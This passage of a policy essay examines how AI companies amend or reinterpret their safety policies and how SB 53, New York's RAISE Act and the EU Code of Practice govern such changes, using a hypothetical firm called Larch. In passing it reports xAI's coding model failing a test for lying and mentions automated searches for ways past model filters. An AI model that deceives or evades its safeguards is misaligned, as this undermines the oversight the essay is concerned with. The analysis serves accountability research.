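If the FTC brought a similar case against Larch over its amendment of 6 March, it would have to show that Larch made a statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Gateway's promise not to rent out details was false from April, while customers were still relying on it. Larch's January policy described how the company would treat future models, and it was accurate until Larch publicly replaced it. Like every such policy, it also provided for its own revision.

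Staff and legislators may have relied on Larch's policy too, but not as consumers. Separate, stricter laws protect investors and cover statements like those in Anthropic's prospectus.

The FTC would have a much easier case over the 20 March amendment. If Larch told customers that its release had complied all along, that would be a false statement about a past event, whatever its policy now said.

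An unfairness claim looks more promising for the events of 6 March, because people cannot avoid an epidemic and the test covers injuries that are likely but have not happened yet. However, the FTC would have to show that selling this model without filters was likely to injure people, and that the benefits did not outweigh the injury. Larch holds most of the evidence on both points. If the FTC could prove both, it would have a case even if Larch had never published a policy. The broken promise mattered much more in Gateway's case, because renting out a customer list is not unfair in itself.

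Asking for consent also doesn't work as well for safety commitments. Gateway could ask each customer for consent and leave out anyone who did not give it, but Larch can't keep its threshold at 50% for the people who object and raise it to 60% for everyone else.

### A promise that one side can rewrite

A customer whose contract includes the safety policy might sue for breach of contract instead. But courts treat a promise as illusory, and so as no promise at all, if the person making it remains free to do as he likes.

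A federal court in Texas applied this rule to retroactive changes in *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009). A customer alleged that the video-rental chain had passed her film choices to Facebook, which showed them to her friends. Blockbuster relied on a clause in its online terms that sent disputes to private arbitration. But the terms also allowed it to change anything at any time, effective as soon as it posted the change. The court held that the arbitration clause was illusory because nothing stopped Blockbuster from rewriting it after a dispute arose and applying the new version to that dispute.

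The Texas Supreme Court upheld an arbitration programme for employees in *In re Halliburton* (2002), even though Halliburton could amend it, because that power was limited. Halliburton had to give ten days' notice before ending the programme, and no amendment applied to a dispute it already knew about. For an AI company, the second limit would come close to a ban on changing a safety commitment after seeing test results.

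The rule on illusory promises can hurt the person who wants the promise kept. It helped Blockbuster's customer because the company was the one trying to enforce the clause. If the hospital group's contract included Larch's safety policy "as amended from time to time" and a court found that promise illusory, the hospital group would lose its claim to the filters. American courts often avoid this result by requiring a company to act in good faith when it uses its power to amend.

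In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length if it does so after a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice, and does not take away benefits that employees have already earned. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers in 1986 that it would retrain them and find them other jobs if theirs were eliminated. It said it would keep this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992, and the court ruled for the company even while assuming that no such change had occurred.

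Anthropic's commitment to pause had a similar history. Anthropic had written an exception into its policy, but in February 2026 it dropped the commitment without using the exception. Under the standard in *Asmus*, the two years and five months that the commitment lasted might well be a reasonable time, but a same-day announcement is hard to call reasonable notice. That standard matters only if the policy was part of someone's contract, which nobody has shown. The general public had no contract, so its protection depends on statutes.

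### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first American statute on these documents. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a company must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards and updates the framework, but the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. If it fails to follow its own framework, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

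Under SB 53, a company can change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The public may learn of a change only after the company has acted on it. If the law had applied to Larch, the company could have raised its threshold on 6 March, released the model on 12 March, and published the new threshold with its reasons on 5 April, 24 days after the release. It would also have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of the release, so an attentive reader might have noticed the change sooner.

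The statute does not specify which version governs a model released after a company changes its framework but before it publishes the change. The Attorney General could argue that a company must comply with its published framework, which was the old one until 5 April. Larch could reply that a 30-day publication deadline makes sense only if a company may change its framework before publishing the new version. The statute also does not define "material" or set a standard for an adequate justification.

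SB 53 prohibits a company from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule should also cover a company's justification for an amendment, which makes the duty to give reasons more demanding. Suppose Larch writes that it raised the threshold because its model fails at a crucial laboratory step, but its emails show that nobody had tested that step. Larch could then face a penalty for the justification, even though it was free to make the amendment. In *Paponette* the government had to produce evidence for its change of policy, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to do so.

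California law also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks and report a violation. If Larch had not yet amended its framework, an employee who reported on 13 March that the release had broken it would be protected. After Larch amended the framework on 6 March, however, there might be no violation to report. The employee would then need reasonable cause to believe that Larch's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, which is harder to establish than a score above a published threshold.

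### New York's RAISE Act

New York's rule on amendments is almost identical. According to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly signed the original bill after legislators agreed to pass her changes in the new year. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

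The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying a material change. It requires slightly more detail in the framework itself. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" thresholds and safeguards, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The public can't sue under this law either.

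New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider further reporting requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. It might therefore see amendments earlier than the statute requires, though it is less clear that it could delay them.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has more detailed rules on updating a framework, but it is optional. A company can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act by following the Code or by other suitable methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

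A company that signs the safety chapter must attach a changelog to every update of its framework, giving the date, the version number and how and why the framework changed. It must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the update. The framework must also remain "at least state-of-the-art", which limits how far a company can loosen it. California and New York have no comparable limit. But the state of the art depends partly on what other companies do, so the limit could weaken if they all loosened their frameworks together.

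The Code could also help the AI Office notice when a company amends its policy as its models approach a threshold. A signatory has to estimate when one of its models will first exceed the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. If Larch had estimated in June that its next model would pass 80% by autumn, the AI Office could have compared that estimate with the decision on 1 July to raise the threshold to 90%.

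At least once a year, a signatory must also assess whether it has followed its framework, and the assessment must cover any lapses and the reasons for them. Anthropic voluntarily published a similar list of its own lapses in October 2024. The European rules on updating do not require signatories to publish the assessment or the changelog.

The Code has a rule similar to a waiting period, which requires a company to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. The rule appears in the section on creating a framework, not the one on updating it, so it may apply only to the first version. If it also covers updates, Larch could not have released a model under its 6 March amendment until 20 March. Anthropic's amendment of May 2025, which came before the Code, would not have met the requirement because Anthropic made it only eight days before the release.

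| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Optional code; Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act due from 2 August 2026 |
| After a change | New text and reasons published within 30 days, if the change is material | Same as California | Changelog for every update; new text to the AI Office within five business days |
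| Limit on loosening | None | None | Framework must stay at least state-of-the-art |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Changing the text before breaking it

California's law treats Larch's two amendments differently, although the public faces the same model with the same missing filters in both cases. If Larch releases the model on 12 March in breach of its 50% threshold and amends the policy on 20 March, it has already violated the law on the day of the release, and the amendment doesn't undo that. Larch also risks a further penalty if it claims to have complied. If Larch instead amends the policy on 6 March, it only has to publish the new threshold and its reasons for the change.

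Legislators had a good reason for the distinction, since they wanted companies to keep their frameworks up to date. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Accardi*, which required officials to follow their regulations until they changed them. But an American agency usually has to invite public comment before it changes its regulations, and a court can set the change aside if the agency's reasons are poor. An AI company in California faces neither check when it changes its framework, though it must not mislead.

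Even the penalty for a clear breach is small for the largest companies. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The company may care more about the publicity or a lawsuit from someone it has harmed.

A vague promise carries even less risk of a penalty. Larch could face a penalty for missing a 50% threshold, but probably not over a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards when risks become serious, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to publish the vaguer promise.

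### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. But on 19 December the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as its framework under the new law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply.

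The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said in its announcement that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond or differed from the law. It also wrote that the law would ensure companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improved or competition grew.

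Less than ten weeks later, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause. The commitment was in its voluntary policy, which Anthropic treats as separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. If that separation holds, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the change, and Anthropic could have kept the commitment and then broken it without facing the law's penalty for failing to follow its own framework.

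The Midas Project, the group behind the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, calls this a dual-track system. In Gallagher's account of its findings, the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is easy to comply with. The group considers this case more important than the alleged breaches by OpenAI, Google and xAI, since current law doesn't address a company that changes its commitments before it would breach them.

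Anthropic's explanation has some merit. If it could be penalized for breaking any commitment in its voluntary policy, it would have good reason to delete the ambitious ones, and readers would learn less about what it thinks necessary. Keeping that policy separate also lets it try ideas such as Risk Reports before it knows whether they work. But readers may assume the detailed policy is the enforceable one. Some of what Anthropic offered in place of the pause also overlaps with its legal obligations. Williams and Freund note that its Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that companies have to give authorities under SB 53 and the European Code, although Anthropic makes much of it public.

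The separation may be less complete than Anthropic suggests. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition, and no clause in the statute lets a company choose which of two such documents counts. Still, the natural reading is that a company must comply with the one it published to satisfy the statute. Even on that reading, the ban on misleading statements covers statements about a company's management of catastrophic risk in general, so Anthropic could be penalised for falsely claiming to have followed its voluntary policy, though not for openly departing from it.

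OpenAI has since adopted the same structure. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 identifies itself as the company's framework under California law, and the Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. The new document has tiers of cyber capability much like "High" and "Critical", but its section on safeguards promises "appropriate" measures instead of listing particular ones for each tier. A complaint like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would now be harder to bring, because OpenAI could answer that the disputed requirement is in the Preparedness Framework, not the new document.

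### Should the law set the standards itself?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked on AI in the White House, thinks that not prescribing safeguards is arguably a strength of SB 53. As Gallagher summarises his argument, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand it should lead. The history of Anthropic's thresholds supports him. If California had written the 2023 definitions into law, companies might still be testing for dangers that those definitions measured badly.

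Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards but objects to leaving the job to the companies that must meet them. She points to accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the rules for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees the non-profit. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, under which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. No such institution exists for AI yet, but if one did, a company could not loosen a standard by itself, although it could lobby the body that wrote it.

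Ball's argument is about the content of safety standards, so it has less force against rules on how companies change them. A legislature could require 30 days' notice before a company loosens a threshold, instead of allowing notice up to 30 days afterwards, without knowing any biology or deciding whether 50% or 60% is right.

### Federal law and the state rules

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could remove California's requirements. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that, according to DWT, directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, and Gallagher reports that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

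Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June proposal as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law. If Congress copied the existing rule on amendments, companies across the country would have to justify material changes, but they would still have 30 days to do it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, at about the same time as OpenAI's proposal. The White House accord of September 2026 and the bill Anthropic circulated in October don't displace the state laws either, since neither is a statute.

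If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, an American company could weaken its framework without telling the public why. It would still have to answer to European regulators if it sold its models in Europe, and to any customer or investor it had misled.

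## What the cases share and which amendment procedures would keep commitments credible

Companies are largely free under the law to choose how they amend their safety policies, so the recent cases are the best guide to what a good procedure should include. The table also includes cases in which a company left its policy unchanged but interpreted it narrowly or ignored it. "Notice" means the time between publishing a change and the decision it affected.

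| Case | Direction | Results known? | Affects past conduct? | Notice | Published reasons | Approved by | Who mainly gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to define ASL-4, March 2025 | Looser | Unclear | No | 52 days | Yes | Board | Anthropic |
| Anthropic narrows insider security, May 2025 | Looser | Very probably | No | 8 days | Yes, but not for the timing | Board | Anthropic |
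| xAI exceeds its limit on lying, August 2025 | Rule not followed | Yes | No | None | Yes, without mentioning the limit | Not stated | xAI |
| OpenAI reads a condition into a safeguard, February 2026 | Looser | Yes | Yes | None | Yes, briefly | Company insiders | OpenAI |
| Google relies on earlier evaluations, February 2026 | Looser | Partly | Yes | None | Only when asked | Not stated | Google |
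| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February 2026 | Mostly looser | Models near the thresholds | No | No pause yet due | Yes, at length | Board | Anthropic |
| Anthropic rewords its novel-weapons threshold, May 2026 | Both | For past models | No | Unclear | Yes | Board | Unclear |
| Anthropic rewords its AI research threshold, July 2026 | Looser | Very probably | No | 7 days | Yes | Board | Anthropic, if anyone |
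| OpenAI adds controls on training, August to November 2026 | Tighter | Yes | No | None | Yes | Management | The public |
| Anthropic delays training and holds releases, November 2026 | Tighter | Yes | No | None | Yes | Management | The public |

None of Anthropic's written amendments changed the status of anything it had already done. The most retroactive changes came from OpenAI and Google, which argued that their existing rules had never required the missing step. They did this without amending the rules, so there was no new version, redline or board vote.

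Companies nearly always explained why the new rule was better, but not why they adopted it when they did. Every change that clearly loosened a rule mainly benefited the company that made it.

Notice shows no such pattern, since companies gave as little when tightening their commitments as when loosening them. Board approval is also weak evidence that a change was sound, because Anthropic's board approved both the useful corrections and the May 2025 footnote. Six of the ten rows are Anthropic's, partly because it numbers its versions and explains its changes. A company that quietly edited a web page would not appear, so the number of rows is a poor way to rank companies.

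### Evidence from across the industry

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+.

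The panel that gave these grades is made up of people who, as Axios pointed out, share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. "Weakened" may also be fairer than "eliminated" for most of the four companies, since METR found conditions for halting development in all their policies in December 2025. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause two months later.

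A company can also fail to keep a commitment without amending it. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each one in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

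The average company satisfied about 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means only that the team didn't find enough public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security private. Some high scores also mean little, because companies automatically passed the indicators on labelling images and audio if they don't generate them.

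The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to vague wording. For example, companies had committed to "protecting children". Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. A company rarely needs to amend a promise this vague, because nobody can show that the company has broken it.

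### What companies already require of themselves

The update provisions that METR collected vary a lot. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon promise to review their policies at least once a year, and Microsoft discusses possible improvements every six months. Google also checks whether it has followed its framework. If a G42 model reaches a threshold, G42 must define a higher one with stronger safeguards. Magic is the only company that must get outside advice before raising a threshold.

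None of the provisions sets a minimum notice period or invites the public to comment on a draft. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish changes "before" they took effect, but version 3.4 allows it to publish them on the same day.

### Fixing the governing version when evaluation begins

On the day a company first tests a model for dangerous abilities, even if the model is only half-trained, it could record which version of its policy governs that model. Later tightening would still apply to the model, but later loosening would apply only to models the company had not yet begun to test.

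This would have changed the outcome for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had almost certainly begun testing it before 14 May 2025, so the older, stricter rule on insiders would have applied to its release. Anthropic would have had to meet that rule or keep equivalent interim measures in place until it could.

The main drawback is administrative, since a company with several models in development might have to follow several versions at once. Anthropic has had trouble keeping even two documents consistent. In October 2026, its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) still described the novel-weapons threshold in words that the company had removed from the policy in May.

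A more serious problem is that a company may discover from a model's own results that the threshold is wrong, and then have to hold back a harmless model. The rule therefore needs an exception that lets outside experts apply the amended policy to a model already in testing if they confirm the evidence. A company could also use the previous model's score as a guide and amend its policy the day before testing begins. A notice period would make that harder.

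### Notice and comment before loosening

Before loosening a rule, a company would publish a draft with its reasons, accept comments for 30 days and answer the main ones. It could not rely on the draft in the meantime, but it could still tighten rules immediately.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite shows how comments can improve a policy. After version 3.0 took effect, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic revised both within six weeks. One defined twice the normal pace of AI progress, and the other covered whether Anthropic could still pause in situations that the policy did not mention. If Anthropic had published a draft first, it could have fixed both passages before the policy took effect, and staff and customers could have objected to losing the commitment to pause. Their objections probably would not have saved the commitment, since Anthropic had been preparing the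 change for a year.

The procedure would delay each loosening by about a month. If Anthropic had needed the May 2025 footnote to release Opus 4, it would have had to wait until 13 June instead of releasing the model on 22 May.

Companies need only state in the draft whether they already have relevant results. They can leave out the model's name and score, which should ease any concern about revealing to rivals that a powerful model is coming.

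### Dated reasons, redlines and an archive

Anthropic already keeps a good archive of the nonbinding goals in its roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves each goal's old wording, its target date, Anthropic's confidence of meeting it, and the outcome. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways past the model's filters at least as well as outside testers. Anthropic met it almost three months early, and the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons.

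The archive also records less successful goals. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed a deadline in a project on extreme security from ten days away to 30 September, saying it had moved resources to more urgent security work. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, but acknowledged that it had not focused on physical security controls, which the original wording included.

Another goal, due on 1 October, concerned Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. In July, it had also changed when it must update the public constitution, and called the change a clarification. The 90-day limit used to run from an internal update, but now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new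 text. Deployment can come much later, so the change loosened the commitment.

Readers can check all this because Anthropic kept the old wording. A full record for a safety policy would also state when staff first proposed each change and which relevant results the company had by then. With that information, outsiders could have judged whether the May 2025 footnote was a response to Opus 4's results.

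Keeping such a record would add a few hours per change to the work of publishing redlines, which Anthropic already does. A company can invent a plausible reason for almost any change. But an employee or reviewer can later show that a specific, dated reason was false, and the company could then face a penalty under California law.

### Approval by people with no stake in the release

Anthropic's financially independent Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained several powers since 2025. Under version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, the trust can order an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. Both the trust and the board must approve any report that relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with its rivals'.

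However, Anthropic doesn't need the trust's consent to change the policy itself and only has to consult it. The board can therefore rewrite the rules over the trust's objection, even though the trust can block some decisions made under them. The simplest reform would be to require the trust's consent before Anthropic loosens a commitment.

It is hard to know whether a veto would have saved the commitment to pause. Anthropic's policy already required it to consult the trust before adopting version 3.0, so either the trust agreed or its objections did not stop the change. A veto might have mattered more in May 2025, if a trustee had asked why Anthropic needed the new footnote that week.

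Other companies would need to find independent approvers. They could borrow Anthropic's test for outside reviewers, which excludes people who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and G42's executive committee would not pass, because their members work for those companies.

Approvers would need time and technical advice, which the company would have to fund without controlling it. They might also be too cautious, since they lose nothing if an amendment is delayed. To limit this, the policy could have them decide only whether the evidence supports the company's reason for the amendment, and require them to publish their answer. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of an annual series, ends with the trust's commentary, so the trust already has a place to publish its answers.

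### Outside rulings on disputed wording

Requiring approval for amendments does not help if a company reinterprets the text instead. To prevent this, the company could name an outside panel in advance and let staff, customers or watchdogs ask the panel for a ruling when a release depends on disputed wording. The panel would rule within 14 days, and the company would follow the stricter reading until then.

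Employees would probably bring most of these disputes, since outsiders rarely hear of them before a release. In early 2026, Anthropic added more ways to report a suspected breach and let staff ask informally whether something would violate the policy. Under version 2.2 of the policy, staff reported suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. They can now choose another executive who does not report to that officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the person who reported from retaliation and update the board every quarter.

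These are improvements, but the people who decide still work for Anthropic or sit on its board. The public may also learn less. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to periodically release information about reports of possible breaches. Under version 3.4, it "may" notify the public if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk.

The panel would have made the biggest difference in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. OpenAI had noticed that its wording was ambiguous, so it would have had to ask for a ruling or apply the misalignment safeguards. The panel might rule for OpenAI within a day if the company had a memo from April 2025 showing what its drafters intended, which outsiders may not otherwise know. The process could delay a company by up to two weeks and would require it to share some confidential documents.

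### Replacing what a company drops

The court in *Coughlan* objected to the closure partly because the health authority had not offered Miss Coughlan an equivalent home. Similarly, a company that drops a safeguard could be required to identify the danger the safeguard addressed and explain what now protects people from it.

The Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in place of its commitment to pause would not fully pass this test, because the public learns about a danger from them but Anthropic can still go ahead. The May 2025 footnote would fail more clearly, since Anthropic offered no new protection against employees with access to its systems. To pass, Anthropic would have had to offer one or openly defend having none.

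This rule need not force companies to replace safeguards that were never useful. As part of its goal on Claude's constitution, Anthropic checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. It stopped doing this routinely after the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. If Anthropic could show that those reviews covered the same problems, they would count as the equivalent, and it would not have to waste staff time inventing a new check.

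### A stated cost for using an escape clause

A company could also state in advance what restrictions it will accept if it uses an escape clause, such as a delay or a limit on sales. For example, it might sell the model only to customers it has vetted for the first 60 days.

Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals' models, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals also requires a public explanation, but sets no expiry date for exceptions. If OpenAI had to renew each exception every 90 days, it could not leave its safeguards lowered after a rival had restored its own.

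xAI might have acted differently if its policy had stated such a cost. The company could have invoked its exception for certain types of release when its coding model failed the test for lying, and accepted limited sales in return. Without using the exception, it would have had no excuse for a general release.

A company can amend its policy instead of breaking it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, and so avoid the penalty. The same penalty should therefore apply to any amendment that loosens a rule for a model already in testing. Rich companies might pay a fine and release the model anyway, so a delay or a limit on sales is likely to work better.

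### Would strict rules make companies promise less?

All these procedures make commitments harder to abandon, but a company can avoid them by promising less. xAI and Anthropic have already dropped specific commitments, and OpenAI's newer framework is vaguer about safeguards than its older one. If these companies had also faced a veto and a penalty, they might have published even less.

Public criticism has a similar effect. A list of broken promises includes only companies that made promises, so a company that promises nothing looks better than one that makes ten serious commitments and breaks two. People who compare companies can correct for this by ranking a missing promise below a broken one.

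Weak amendment rules have not produced precise promises. The White House commitments carried no penalties, and many were still vague. In METR's survey, all six companies that name someone to review or approve changes have capability thresholds, compared with three of the six that name no one. We would not expect this pattern if stricter procedures mainly discouraged specific commitments, though it may only mean that careful companies do both.

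Vague commitments also make good procedures more important. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, observed that Anthropic had replaced some specific safeguards with a duty to argue that its safeguards were adequate. The critique accepted that companies can't work out every safeguard in advance, but argued that this makes procedural checks much more important. Mowshowitz made a similar point about version 3.0, writing that "the central principle is trust" because Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

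The best answer to the objection is to apply the strictest procedures to only a few commitments. A company could label each statement in its policy as a plan, a goal or a binding commitment. It would keep old versions and dated reasons for changes to all of them, but need outside approval only to loosen a binding commitment. Anthropic has moved in this direction by describing its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". Its earlier policy was less clear, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky acknowledged that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

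Some companies would then label everything a goal. An amendment procedure can't prevent that, so customers or legislators would have to insist on a minimum set of binding commitments. But readers can see on the first day that a policy contains no commitments, whereas if a company can drop a commitment overnight, they may not learn that it's gone until they need it.

### One amendment from draft to release

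Suppose Larch's January policy included all seven procedures. On 2 March, Larch begins testing its new model and records that the January version governs that model. The model scores 56% on its best run and 48% on average, and the filters are not ready.

A manager suggests that "score" in the policy means the average, so Larch can release the model without filters. An employee disagrees and asks the outside panel to decide. Larch used the best score for its previous model, so the panel rules on 5 March that Larch must do the same now.

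On 6 March Larch publishes a draft that raises the threshold from 50% to 60%. It discloses that it has had a score between those figures since 2 March, and explains that novices using the model failed at the most important laboratory step. For models that score between the old and new thresholds, it proposes to check customers' identities and monitor their biology questions instead of applying the filters the old threshold required.

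During the 30-day comment period, a biologist asks how long the novices had practised. They had practised for one afternoon. Larch repeats the experiment with two weeks of practice, and they still fail.

Three independent approvers then accept Larch's evidence but not the threshold it proposed. Larch has shown that a model scoring 56% is not dangerous in this way, but this is little evidence about a model scoring 59%. The approvers agree to a threshold of 57%, together with the identity checks and monitoring, and it takes effect on 10 April.

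The new threshold applies automatically only to models that Larch has not yet begun to test. For the current model, Larch can use the exception for thresholds that outside experts have found to be wrong, but it must then sell only to vetted customers for 60 days, so general sales could begin on 9 June. Alternatively, Larch could finish the filters and test them against the 100 hours of attacks that the January version requires, which would take one team less than three working weeks. If the filters are ready for testing by early May and pass, Larch can begin general sales sooner by following its original rule.
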